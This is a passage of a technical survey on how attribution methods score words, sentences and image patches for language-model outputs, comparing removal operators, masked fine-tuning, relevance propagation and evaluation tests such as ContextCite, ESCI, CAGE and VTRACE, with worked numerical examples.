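| Removal operator | What happens to "witty" | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | It disappears and the text closes up | The text may be ungrammatical or change its meaning |
| Padding or unknown-word token | A token with another purpose replaces it | The model rarely or never sees this token in such a place |
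| Zero embedding | Its embedding becomes a list of zeros | No real word has this embedding |
| Mask token | A token that stands for a hidden word replaces it | The classifier may have forgotten what the token means |
| Attention mask | The other tokens stop attending to it | Ordinary training texts have no such gaps |
| Likely substitutes | Other words replace it, and the outputs are averaged | The substitutes can add new content |

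In *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) object that a list of zeros may carry information for the model, so they learn a replacement embedding instead. Removing words with the attention mask is similar to dropping image patches in a vision transformer.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared five of these operators on BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that learned by predicting hidden words. They fine-tuned each model ten times on SST-2, a set of short film reviews, and on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They then chose 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens at random and removed the same ones with every operator, so any difference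 in accuracy came from the operator.

The mask token and the attention mask lowered accuracy the least. On film reviews, zero embeddings lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than the mask token did, and deletion lowered RoBERTa's by up to 4.72 points more than the attention mask did. With likely substitutes, accuracy was regularly more than 10 points below that of the best operator. Hase and colleagues use accuracy as a sign of how familiar the altered text is, but this may underrate substitutes. When most of a review is missing, the substituted words can express a different opinion, which lowers accuracy even if the text reads naturally.

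### Averaging over likely substitutes

Kim and colleagues call their version of the last operator input marginalization. BERT suggests words w for the empty position and gives each a likelihood. The classifier's output without word i is then a weighted average:

p(positive | x without i) = Σ p(w | rest of the text) × p(positive | x with w in position i)

The word's score is the difference between the log odds of "positive" for the original review and the log odds of this average. In the example with the comma, "not" would cut the classifier's probability to 0.457. But BERT gives "not" a likelihood of only 0.002, so it lowers the average by about 0.001.

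BERT has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, and trying all of them for every word would be slow. Kim and colleagues skipped tokens with a likelihood below 0.00001, which left 791 on average and hardly changed the scores. They also used reviews in which people had labelled the sentiment of individual words. Neutral words had an average score of 0.053 with input marginalization and 0.175 with padding.

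Input marginalization is a conditional average, like the one that fills in a debt ratio from people with similar incomes, and it has a related problem. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) point out in *Double Trouble* that a word that is easy to guess from its neighbours always scores close to zero. In "hot air balloons", BERT gives "hot" a likelihood of 0.9997, so the average is almost entirely the classifier's output for the original text. Suppose a classifier returns 0.9 with the original word and 0.1 with any other. If the original word has a likelihood of 0.98, the average is 0.884 and the word scores only 0.016, even though replacing it lowers the output by 0.8. This affects many words, because BERT guessed the missing word correctly about 49 to 65 per cent of the time on three datasets.

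Pham and colleagues also question the test that Kim and colleagues used to show that their method, input marginalization, was better. The test replaces the top-scoring words with BERT's suggestions, which is close to what input marginalization does. The table shows the results on SST-2 (lower is better) for this test and for one that deletes the words.

| How the test removes words | Scores from input marginalization | Scores from deleting one word |
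|---|---|---|
| BERT's top suggestion | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| Deletion | 0.473 | 0.424 |

Each method scores best on the test that removes words the same way the method does. When Pham and colleagues instead retrained classifiers on the altered reviews, they found no evidence that input marginalization was better than deletion.

One reason is that deleting a single word does little harm on average, lowering accuracy by only 1 to 5 percentage points on the three datasets. LIME removes about half of the words at a time, which lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points. Filling those gaps with BERT's suggestions improved LIME slightly but consistently in the retraining tests, though it did not bring the scores closer to the words people had highlighted. Natural replacements therefore seem more useful when many words are missing.

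### The mask token after fine-tuning

During pretraining, a mask token replaces roughly 15 per cent of the tokens in a text, and BERT and RoBERTa learn to predict the hidden ones. A developer then fine-tunes the model on complete reviews, which contain no mask tokens, and the model may lose its ability to handle them. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) tested this in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* by masking every token, so that only the length of the text remained. A classifier should then do at least as well as one that always guesses the most common class, but RoBERTa did worse after ordinary fine-tuning.

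Hase and colleagues explain why this is a problem even if the model is exactly the one the user wants to explain. They argue that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but on unfamiliar inputs the output also depends on random starting weights and the developer's settings. They reject the usual complaint that nobody can tell whether missing information or strange input lowered the output. For a fixed model, they argue, replacing the words changed the output, so there is no such ambiguity.

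One example is a BERT classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the only word always leaves a lone mask token, which never appeared in the dictionary. Suppose two training runs both give "pleasant" a probability of 0.9, but one gives the mask token 0.3 and the other gives it 0.8. The word's score, which is the drop in probability when it is masked, is 0.6 in the first run and 0.1 in the second, even though both classifiers treat "pleasant" the same way.

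Masked fine-tuning repairs this by showing the model masked reviews during training:

1. Split each training batch in half and leave one half unchanged.
2. For each review in the other half, pick a masking rate between 0 and 100 per cent at random.
3. Mask that share of its tokens, chosen at random, and train the model to predict the usual label.
4. Include both masked and unmasked reviews in the validation data that decide when training stops.

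Madsen and colleagues found that masked fine-tuning did not reduce accuracy on unmasked text across 16 datasets, though training took somewhat longer. After this fine-tuning, the models did about as well as guessing the most common class when every token was masked. In a statistical test of the models' internal activations, masked texts were consistently in-distribution only after masked fine-tuning.

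Hase and colleagues had earlier used a similar procedure, which removed between 50 and 95 per cent of the tokens from a copy of each text. It lowered accuracy on complete texts by 0.7 points on average, but raised accuracy on texts with missing words by as much as 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between removal operators.

Madsen and colleagues then compared attribution methods on the repaired models. They masked the highest-scoring tokens, recalculated the scores, and repeated this until every token was masked. The table shows how many percentage points lower accuracy on SST-2 was than under random masking, averaged over the whole process. A larger gap is better.

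| Method | With signs | Without signs |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out with the mask token | 51.6 | 16.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 31.8 | 13.7 |
| Gradient times embedding | −3.7 | 7.1 |
| Size of the gradient | Has no sign | 12.2 |

Leave-one-out leads mostly because its scores are signed. A method with signed scores can mask only the words that support the prediction, which pushes the classifier towards the opposite label. Leave-one-out also benefits from removing words in the same way as the test. Madsen and colleagues could not measure how much masked fine-tuning improved the attributions, because their test isn't valid when masked inputs are out of distribution for the model.

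Developers should do this training before they deploy the classifier, because doing it afterwards would mean explaining a different model from the one deployed. If they can't change the model, they can correct its outputs instead. Sridhar and colleagues tested their correction, MCal, on medical exam questions with the language model Llama-3.1-8B, replacing missing words with "UNKWORDS". Fitting a separate correction for each share of missing words reduced the bias more than using a single correction throughout. A sentiment classifier with two classes would need only six fitted numbers per correction.

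### Redundant words and negation

Leave-one-out scores can miss important words that can substitute for each other, even when the mask is one the model saw in training. If either "gorgeous" or "seductive" is enough to make the review positive, both get a leave-one-out score of zero. Madsen and colleagues recalculate the scores after each removal, which helps because "seductive" becomes important once "gorgeous" is gone.

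Another approach looks for the smallest set of words that preserves the prediction, but this can leave out words the model used. De Cao and colleagues illustrate this with a network that decides whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. A single 8 gives the same answer as the full sequence, so the search discards everything else. But the network was more than 99 per cent accurate, which it could achieve only by counting all the 8s and 1s. De Cao and colleagues call this error hindsight bias. A word may turn out to be unnecessary even though the model had to read it to decide.

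DiffMask trains a small additional network to predict from the model's hidden layers which tokens are safe to remove. On the counting task, it kept every digit at the embedding layer, where the model had not yet combined the digits with the question. One layer later, it kept only the 8s and 1s.

Negation causes a different problem, because the effect of one word depends on another. Suppose a classifier gives these probabilities that a review is positive:

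| Words present | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| "good" | 0.9 |
| "not" | 0.3 |
| "not good" | 0.1 |

Removing "not" raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, so its leave-one-out score is −0.8. Removing "good" raises it to 0.3, so "good" scores −0.2, as if it were a negative word. The Shapley values are −0.5 for "not" and 0.1 for "good", because they also include the effect of "good" on its own. Treating "not good" as a single feature gives it a score of −0.4 and avoids the disagreement, but someone must decide which words belong together.

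Word scores can still show that a classifier misses such combinations. Kim and colleagues describe a positive review, "if Steven Soderbergh's 'Solaris' is a failure it is a glorious failure", which two classifiers rated negative. In both, "failure" had a very high score for the negative class. This suggests that the word led to the negative ratings and that the classifiers missed the praise in "glorious failure".

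### Input reduction

If low-scoring words don't matter, removing them should leave a short text that still makes sense as a reason for the prediction. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) used input reduction to test this in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. Input reduction repeatedly removes the lowest-scoring word and recalculates the scores for the remaining text, as long as the prediction stays the same.

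They used SNLI and two question-answering tasks, one about written passages and one about images. They shortened only the question, or the second sentence in SNLI. A version of the method that searched for the shortest possible text often left only one or two words. The question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", yet the model gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

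People could not make sense of the leftover words. On questions about passages, their F1 score fell from 80.6 to 31.7. When asked to choose between the leftover words and a random selection of the same length, they chose each about half the time.

In another question, about where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, the procedure removed "Broncos" first. The passage mentioned two teams, so a person could no longer tell which one the question was about, but the model's confidence stayed close to 0.9. Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, since ordinary training never trains a model to give low confidence on meaningless text.

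The low score for "Broncos" therefore accurately described a flawed model. But it would be a mistake to present the leftover words as the reason for the original answer. Removing a word can also completely change the scores of the others. In one question, "advertisement" was the most important word at the second step and the least important at the third, although the procedure had removed only the least important word in between. Its score at one step was therefore a poor guide to its role in a slightly shorter question.

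Feng and colleagues lessened the problem by fine-tuning the models to be uncertain about reduced inputs. Accuracy on complete inputs hardly changed, and the average length of the reduced questions about passages rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words. Masked fine-tuning should have a similar effect, since a model that often has to guess the label of a mostly masked review learns to be less certain when little text is left.

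### Gradients and attention weights

Gradients are hard to interpret for text. Because words don't vary continuously, gradient methods work on a token's embedding, which gives a separate derivative for every number in it. They then have to combine these derivatives into one score. If "witty" has the embedding (1, 2) and the gradient is (3, −1), common rules give:

| Rule | Score for "witty" |
|---|---|
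| Add the derivatives | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Add their absolute values | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Multiply by the embedding, then add | 3 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 1 |

Adding the derivatives can hide a word's influence. A gradient of (3, −3) sums to zero, even though the output responds strongly to both numbers. Adding absolute values avoids this but doesn't show whether the word makes the review more positive or more negative. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding is the text version of gradient times input, so it estimates the effect of setting the embedding to zero. Feng and colleagues found that this estimate selected the same words for removal as true leave-one-out scores. In Madsen and colleagues' tests on SST-2, however, the signed version did worse than random masking.

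Researchers have disputed whether attention weights explain anything, though they seem easier to read because each token already has one. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) compared them with gradients and leave-one-out scores. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), the comparison found no consistent correlation, and many other sets of weights, including shuffled ones, gave similar outputs. In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith changed the weights and concluded that attention predicts importance only noisily and is "by no means a fail-safe indicator". Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that such results do not rule out attention as an explanation in every case, and proposed four tests for when it can serve as one. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that most of this debate concerned simple networks with a single attention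 mechanism, unlike transformers, and asks why anyone would use attention when saliency methods exist for the same purpose.

### Replacements written by another model

A test can have a second language model rewrite the important words instead of leaving a gap. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, trained such editors to fill gaps to fit a given label. Their test hides the 10 per cent of tokens with the highest scores, and the editor fills the gaps to try to make the classifier switch to its second choice. If this fails, the test hides another 10 per cent, up to half the text. The better the attribution, the fewer tokens the editor should need to replace.

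The experiments used two versions of Gemma-2b, a small language model that generates text. One was fine-tuned for each task, and the other was a general-purpose version trained to follow instructions. A text counted as off-distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99 per cent of the original reviews. The table gives the percentage of altered SST-2 reviews that counted as off-distribution, across three attribution methods.

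| Replacement | Fine-tuned model | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Text from an editor | 0.4 to 2.0 | 1.3 to 10.9 |
| Deletion | 0.3 to 2.3 | 19.9 to 81.4 |
| Attention mask | 0 to 0.1 | 62.6 to 80.9 |

With mask tokens, more than 90 per cent of reviews crossed the threshold for the general-purpose model. The low figures for the fine-tuned model may mean that it copes well with damaged text, or that it has become worse at recognising unusual text, since fine-tuning can weaken a model's general knowledge of language.

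For the fine-tuned model on SST-2, one editor had to rewrite an average of 33.5 per cent of the tokens when they were chosen by gradient size, 35.5 per cent when they were chosen by leave-one-out scores and 44.6 per cent when they were chosen at random. Integrated Gradients needed 45.7 per cent, but this version used only five points on the path, and its inventors recommend 20 to 300. For the general-purpose model the differences were smaller, and on news articles no method consistently beat random choices. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also found that the rankings of the methods were similar across the three editors for both models, while the other replacements gave inconsistent rankings for the general-purpose model.

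However, an editor replaces a word instead of only removing it. Changing "gorgeous" to "dreary" adds evidence for the opposite label, so the test measures how easily replacing a word can reverse the prediction. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge that the editor may also exploit a shortcut in the classifier.

### Random controls under two operators

The usual sufficiency test keeps the top-scoring words and removes the rest. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) also compares these words with 50 random sets of the same size, and repeats the comparison with a second removal operator. The first operator deletes the words outside the set. The second, called retrieval infill, replaces them with tokens from other texts, leaving out tokens that give away the label.

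In their worked example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for "positive" and an empty review 0.50. Attention picks out "gorgeous" and "seductive". The share of the prediction that survives is

(score with the chosen words − score of the empty review) / (score of the full review − score of the empty review)

| | Deletion | Retrieval infill |
|---|---|---|
| Resulting text | "gorgeous seductive" | "gorgeous a seductive an" |
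| Score | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Share of the prediction that survives | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Random sets beaten (win rate) | 92% | 68% |

Basu and Chakraborty call the two words "faithful" under deletion but only "weakly faithful" under infill, although any win rate above 60 per cent is faithful on their own scale. Very short texts also limit the test. If the features are the five words of this review, there are only ten possible pairs, so about five of the 50 random draws would be "gorgeous" and "seductive" again. Ties count as losses, so 92 per cent is about the highest win rate possible.

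The full study covers seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English tasks: short film reviews (SST-2), long film reviews (IMDB), news topics, and e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with human highlights. Basu and Chakraborty used 500 texts per task and kept the 20 per cent of tokens ranked highest by attention or by gradients. The table shows some of the win rates for attention, in per cent.

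| Model and task | Deletion | Retrieval infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | 86.4 | 42.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | 77.3 | 77.5 |
| GPT-2, short reviews | 60.6 | 52.4 |
| Llama 3.2, long reviews | 71.3 | 91.8 |

The 44-point gap for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI is unusually large. The median gap across the short-text tasks was 1.7 points, but in five of the 28 combinations of model and task, switching between deletion and infill moved attention across the paper's 55 per cent threshold for positive evidence. The choice can also reverse a comparison between methods. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, the gradient win rate barely changed (83.7 and 83.4 per cent), while attention went from slightly better than gradient under deletion to far worse under infill.

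Neither deletion nor infill is always stricter. On long reviews, infill gave most models higher win rates, probably because deleting four fifths of a long text damages it badly. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and treating any gap between them as uncertainty about the explanation. The wording of the prompt also adds uncertainty. With five prompts for the same short reviews, GPT-2's win rate for attention ranged from 43 to 73 per cent.

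Under deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method had a win rate below 50 per cent, so the chosen words did worse than random ones. Fourteen of the 18 used gradients. Half of the 18 were close to chance, with win rates above 45 per cent, but some failures were extreme. For one review containing "gorgeous, witty, seductive", the gradient method on Llama 3.1 selected "a" rather than any of the adjectives, and its win rate was zero under both operators.

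Agreement with people did not predict these results. For three models on e-SNLI, Basu and Chakraborty measured the overlap between the chosen tokens and the words people had highlighted, then correlated it with the win rate for the same text. All the correlations were between −0.04 and 0.04. With about 400 texts per model, the study could easily have missed a correlation below 0.14, but it would have detected a strong relation between plausibility and faithfulness.

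## Tracing a generated answer back to its prompt

A chatbot that answers a question about a long report may write several hundred words. Tracing the answer back to its source sentences requires choosing which part of the answer to explain, how finely to divide the prompt, and what to substitute for each piece that is removed. The last choice is harder than it was for film reviews, because many text generators are trained without a mask token.

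### Choosing the output and the features

The broadest quantity to trace back to the prompt is the log-probability of the whole answer, summed over its tokens. To measure how it depends on the prompt, one changes the prompt, keeps the original answer fixed and recomputes the probability of each answer token. Each changed prompt takes only one forward pass, because the model doesn't generate new text. But the sum mixes parts of the answer, such as a name, a date and a reason, that may each draw on a different part of the prompt. Restricting the sum to one sentence of the answer helps to separate them.

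To find out why a model made a particular mistake, one can compare a single token with an alternative. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, did this for failures of the Qwen3 language models on standard benchmarks. One prompt asked for a travel itinerary in the style of Shakespeare and prohibited commas. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, began "In the land of thy golden halls" and then wrote a comma. The number to explain is the difference between two logits:

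Δ = logit of the comma − logit of "and"

The softmax divides both tokens' exponentiated logits by the same total, so Δ is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. A Δ of 1 means the comma is 2.7 times as likely as "and". Anything in the prompt that raises both logits equally does not change Δ. Words with positive scores favour the comma, and words with negative scores favour "and". The instruction word "commas" got the negative score it should have had in Qwen3-4B, but not in the smaller Qwen3-0.6B.

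Many failures can't be traced to a single token. Tan and colleagues accepted an alternative token only if it put the answer back on a correct path, and they found a suitable pair of tokens for only 17 to 41 per cent of the failures on each of four benchmarks. Even when they found a pair, the scores could not explain many errors in mathematics. After writing that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4, Qwen3-0.6B gave 0 a higher probability than 1 as the next digit, probably because of its arithmetic and not because of any word in the prompt. Reading the heatmaps also took judgement. Two annotators agreed on the type of failure in only 39 to 58 per cent of cases before they discussed their definitions, and in 83 per cent of the coding cases afterwards.

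The size of the features matters because prompts can be very long. Those in one of the four benchmarks, GAIA2, averaged 12,374 tokens. Leave-one-out scores for single tokens would need as many runs, and the resulting heatmap would be too long to read. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* for scoring sentences, saying that a single token is ambiguous while a sentence expresses a complete thought. Sentence scores are less specific, though, so a high score for "The drug did not reduce pain" doesn't show whether "not" affected the output.

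### Dropping sentences at random

ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies LIME's idea of a linear surrogate to answers based on supplied documents. Its features are usually sentences:

1. Let the model answer the question from the full text, and keep that answer.
2. Make shortened copies of the text, dropping each sentence with a probability of one half.
3. Run the model on each copy with the question, and record the log-probability of the original answer. ContextCite actually uses the log odds, but for a long answer with a tiny probability the two are almost equal.
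4. Use Lasso to fit a linear surrogate that predicts the recorded values from the sentences present in each copy. The coefficients are the sentences' scores.

Lasso sets most coefficients to zero, which suits answers that depend on only a few sentences. It also reduces the number of model runs needed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that running the model on about 32 shortened copies could be enough even for texts with hundreds of sentences, whereas leave-one-out scores need one run per sentence.

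Randomly dropping sentences also helps when the prompt repeats information. Suppose two sentences both state the year a bridge opened. The answer "It opened in 1932" has a log-probability of −2 if at least one of them is present and −10 if both are missing, so both leave-one-out scores are zero. In ContextCite's copies, the average log-probability is −2 when the first sentence is present. When it is absent, the second is present half the time, so the average is −6. The same holds with the two sentences swapped, so each scores 4, minus a small reduction by Lasso.

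This method fails when the prompt repeats a fact more often. If ten sentences state the year, a given one matters only in copies that are missing the other nine, which is one copy in 512. Each sentence then scores 8/512, or about 0.016, and a sample of 32 copies would almost certainly miss the effect. Grouping the ten sentences first would be a better way to find out where the year came from.

### Models that return only text

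ContextCite needs the probability of a fixed answer, which some commercial models don't provide. Without it, one can still drop sentences from the prompt, but the model has to generate a new answer each time, and the only evidence of the dropped sentences' influence is how much the new answer differs from the original. Rezaee and colleagues built a version of LIME that works this way. It used up to 1,000 queries per prompt, and prompts of about 15 sentences always reached that limit.

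The paper's own method, ESCI, queries the model only during training. It collects 20,000 answers and trains a small network to assign a low number, called the energy, to real pairs of prompts and answers and a high one to mismatched pairs. Many of the mismatched pairs combine part of one prompt with part of the answer to another. A second network then learns to pick out the prompt sentences that have a low energy with a chosen sentence of the answer. LIME makes 1,000 queries for each prompt, so ESCI uses fewer queries in total after 20 prompts.

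The mismatched parts are essential. When Rezaee and colleagues trained the first network only to recognise the model's own answers among those of people and other models, it mostly learned style. It picked the true source sentence over a distractor on the same topic in 57 per cent of cases, compared with 95 per cent after both kinds of training.

In the faithfulness test, models wrote short biographies from lists of facts. The test measures how much of a chosen sentence remains when the model is given only the selected facts, then subtracts how much remains when it is given only the others. The table shows this difference (higher is better) for Llama-3.1-8B, using three measures of how much remains.

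| How the facts were selected | Logical entailment | Sentence similarity | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| LIME without probabilities | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Matching words in the fact and the answer | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Asking Llama itself | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| At random | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

LIME beats ESCI on all three measures, for Gemma-2-9B as well, so ESCI saves queries but loses some faithfulness. Simple word matching has by far the best result for log-likelihood, probably because the biographies repeat many facts almost word for word. Answers that combine or paraphrase their sources would be a harder test. Asking the model itself to explain its answer did worse than ESCI on every measure for Llama, but for Gemma it gave the largest entailment gap of all the black-box methods, at 0.289.

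### Equal amounts of retained input

The gap also depends on how many facts a method selects. If a method selected every fact, removing them all would leave an empty prompt, which should give about the largest gap possible. ESCI's training penalises long selections, so part of LIME's lead may come from selecting more facts.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, identified the same weakness in two popular tests, Soft-NS and Soft-NC. These are versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness that avoid a fixed cut-off between important and unimportant tokens. Both require token scores between 0 and 1. The sufficiency test, Soft-NS, keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, replaces the embeddings of the rest with zeros, and measures how close the model's predictions stay to the original ones. The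 comprehensiveness test, Soft-NC, removes each token with a probability equal to its score and measures how far the predictions move.

A method with higher scores on average keeps more of the text in the sufficiency test, so the predictions change less, and removes more of it in the comprehensiveness test, so they change more. Both effects improve its results. A method that gave every token a score of 0.99 would therefore do very well on both tests without distinguishing any token from another. Reporting the two results together exposes other faults but doesn't protect against this one.

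The correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a fixed target π:

(1/m) × Σ sᵢ^α = π

Suppose one method scores three words 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another scores all three 0.8. The first keeps 1.5 words on average and the second keeps 2.4. If the target average score is 0.5, the first method's scores stay the same, while raising the second method's scores to a power of about 3.1 changes each from 0.8 to 0.5. Both methods now keep 1.5 words on average, but the first usually keeps the word it ranks highest. Repeating the test with different targets shows whether a method finds a few words that are enough for the prediction or a larger set that is necessary for it.

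With this control, Huang and Chan's gradient method did well on comprehensiveness for Llama and Mistral models, but no method was consistently best on sufficiency. The control equalises the amount of text but does not change the removal operator, so the models still receive all-zero embeddings.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) doesn't remove anything. It starts with the output to be explained, calls this number the relevance, and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

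relevance sent to input i = (wᵢxᵢ / Σ wₖxₖ) × relevance of the unit

Suppose a unit computes 2x₁ − x₂ from inputs of 3 and 2. The contributions are 6 and −2, which sum to 4. If the unit has a relevance of 8, the first input gets 8 × 6/4 = 12 and the second gets 8 × (−2/4) = −4, so the total is still 8. When contributions nearly cancel, dividing by their sum can produce very large scores, so implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator.

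Attention needs a further rule because it multiplies attention weights by values (the information each token passes on), and both depend on the prompt. Suppose two tokens have weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and values of 4 and −2. Their contributions are 3 and −0.5, which add up to 2.5. If this result has a relevance of 5, the tokens' shares are 6 and −1. An older variant, CP-LRP, treats the weights as constants and assigns the full 6 and −1 to the values. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, assigns half of each share, 3 and −0.5, to the values. The other half goes to the weights and from there to the calculations that produced them, so AttnLRP can also credit a token for directing the model's attention.

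AttnLRP computes its scores in one backward pass, using a modified form of gradient times input, which makes it practical for prompts with thousands of tokens. Its rules don't always keep the total constant, so the scores may not add up to the output.

Tan and colleagues compared three methods on 60 of their failure cases. They masked the highest-scoring tokens one at a time until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice.

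| Method | Tokens masked, on average | Cases in which the first choice changed |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% |
| Plain gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

Both forms of relevance propagation clearly beat the plain gradient, and the difference between them is small. However, the test counts any change in the model's top prediction as a success, even a change to another wrong token. It also lacks a control with randomly chosen tokens, and masking two arbitrary words might sometimes change the prediction too. Tan and colleagues did not include stronger competitors such as Integrated Gradients or leave-one-out scores in this comparison.

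They also applied AttnLRP to larger models on the same failures. Where a larger model preferred the right token, the scores of the instructions had become negative, which they take as evidence that the model had learned to follow instructions. Some of this shift is nearly automatic, because relevance propagation divides up the logit difference, which is negative whenever the model prefers the right token.

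### Answers that depend on earlier reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps before the final answer. Suppose a prompt contains the sentences "Ana has three boxes of four pens" and "She gives two away". The model writes "Ana has 12 pens" and then "She has 10 left". Removing the sentence about the boxes while keeping the first step leaves the final answer just as likely, because the 12 is still in the model's own text. The sentence therefore gets a score of zero, although the answer depends on it.

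Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, include these indirect effects. Their method, CAGE, uses any existing attribution method to score the influence of all earlier sentences on each generated one. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. For the pens, the result might be:

| Generated sentence | Influence of "three boxes" | Influence of "gives two away" | Influence of "12 pens" |
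|---|---|---|---|
| "Ana has 12 pens" | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| "She has 10 left" | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The final answer takes 0.7 of its influence from the step about 12 pens, which took 0.9 of its own from the boxes. The boxes therefore get 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and the sentence about giving pens away gets 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37. For longer chains, with all the influences in a matrix A, the total is

A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

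Each further power adds paths that are one step longer, and I is the identity matrix.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five underlying methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. In maths problems padded with irrelevant sentences, they counted how many of the necessary sentences received a roughly equal share of the credit. CAGE improved this figure in 17 of 20 comparisons. For Qwen 4B with sentence-by-sentence removal, the figure rose from 0.19 to 0.44. This measure assumes that the model used every sentence a person would need, and used them about equally, so it comes closer to measuring plausibility than faithfulness. The deletion tests are better evidence, and in these CAGE had a smaller area under the curve in all 40 comparisons on the maths problems, by 16 per cent on average. The study compared CAGE only with the same five methods without indirect effects, so it doesn't show how CAGE compares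 with ContextCite.

The rescaling makes the influences on each sentence add up to 1, so even when the model wrote a sentence mainly from its own stored knowledge, the sentences before it still share full credit for it. Setting negative scores to zero also hides any sentence that counted against the answer.

### Prompts with images and text

When a prompt contains a photograph and a question, saliency methods have to rank image patches and words on one scale. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing the Evidence* that existing methods rank words above image patches. When one model correctly counted two dogs in a picture, none of the ten highest-scoring tokens from either of two methods was an image patch, and many were option letters or punctuation marks.

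The VTRACE method first scores direct influences between tokens from the model's attention calculations. It then adds up all indirect paths with nearly the same matrix formula as CAGE. In a photograph of a police officer, the officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 patches by direct influence. Following only the strongest path through the reasoning raised it to 51st, and adding all paths raised it to second.

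To put patches and words on one scale, VTRACE replaces all image tokens, all text tokens or both with the embedding of the padding token, and measures how far the log-probability of the answer falls each time. Suppose it falls by 20 without the image, by 50 without the text and by 60 without either. The Shapley values for the two parts are

image: ½(20 + 60 − 50) = 15

text: ½(50 + 60 − 20) = 45

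VTRACE scales the patch scores so that the image has a quarter of the total score. For example, if the patch scores add up to 1 and the word scores to 9, VTRACE multiplies every patch score by 3, which gives the patches 3 of the new total of 12.

Yuan and colleagues compared VTRACE with seven earlier methods on six sets of visual reasoning problems. When they removed or restored patches and words together, the insertion score improved by 7.1 per cent on average and the deletion score by 18.0 per cent. The rescaling step gives VTRACE an advantage in this test, because both use the likelihood of the original answer. But rescaling can't change how the patches rank against each other, so a test on patches alone measures the effect of the other steps. In that test, VTRACE reached an insertion score of 0.600 on MMStar, one of the six sets, compared with 0.563 for the best competitor, AttnLRP.

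### Missing words in a text generator

Nearly every study of text generators removes parts of the prompt at some point, if only to test the scores, but studies differ in what they put in their place. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a mask token.

| Work | What it removes | What the model reads instead |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | Sentences | Nothing, as the text closes up |
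| Walker and Ewetz | Sentences | Tokens that mark the end of a text |
| Yuan and colleagues | The whole image or the whole text | Padding |
| Huang and Chan | Tokens | Embeddings of zeros |
| Qin and colleagues | Words | A mask token |

Qin and colleagues accept that grey pixels and zeros can add artificial information, but argue that a mask token removes a word's meaning without making the input off-distribution. Other results contradict this. Basu and Chakraborty found masking degenerate in models of this kind, and most masked reviews were off-distribution for the general-purpose model that Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested.

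The disagreement affects what Qin and colleagues can conclude. They break a model's output down into the effects of combinations of words. For "green hand", an idiom for a beginner, the effect of the combination is

v(both words) − v("green" only) − v("hand" only) + v(neither)

where v is the model's output with the missing words masked. They prove that such effects add up exactly to the output for every masked version of the text. But this is true by algebra whatever replaces the missing words, so the proof doesn't support the mask token. In their experiments, small changes to the wording around a question altered 60 to 80 per cent of the strongest effects even when the model's answer stayed the same. They see this as hidden instability in the model's reasoning. It could also come in part from erratic responses to masked text.

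Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) take the opposite position from Qin's group in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They argue that a model trained only to predict the next word has no learned representation of missing information, so zeros and padding are off-distribution for it. They propose a diffusion language model, which learns to restore text after a random share of its tokens, from none to all, has been replaced by mask tokens. Such a model has been trained with mask tokens in every kind of position, much like RoBERTa after masked fine-tuning. Their model, Steerling-8B, comes within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

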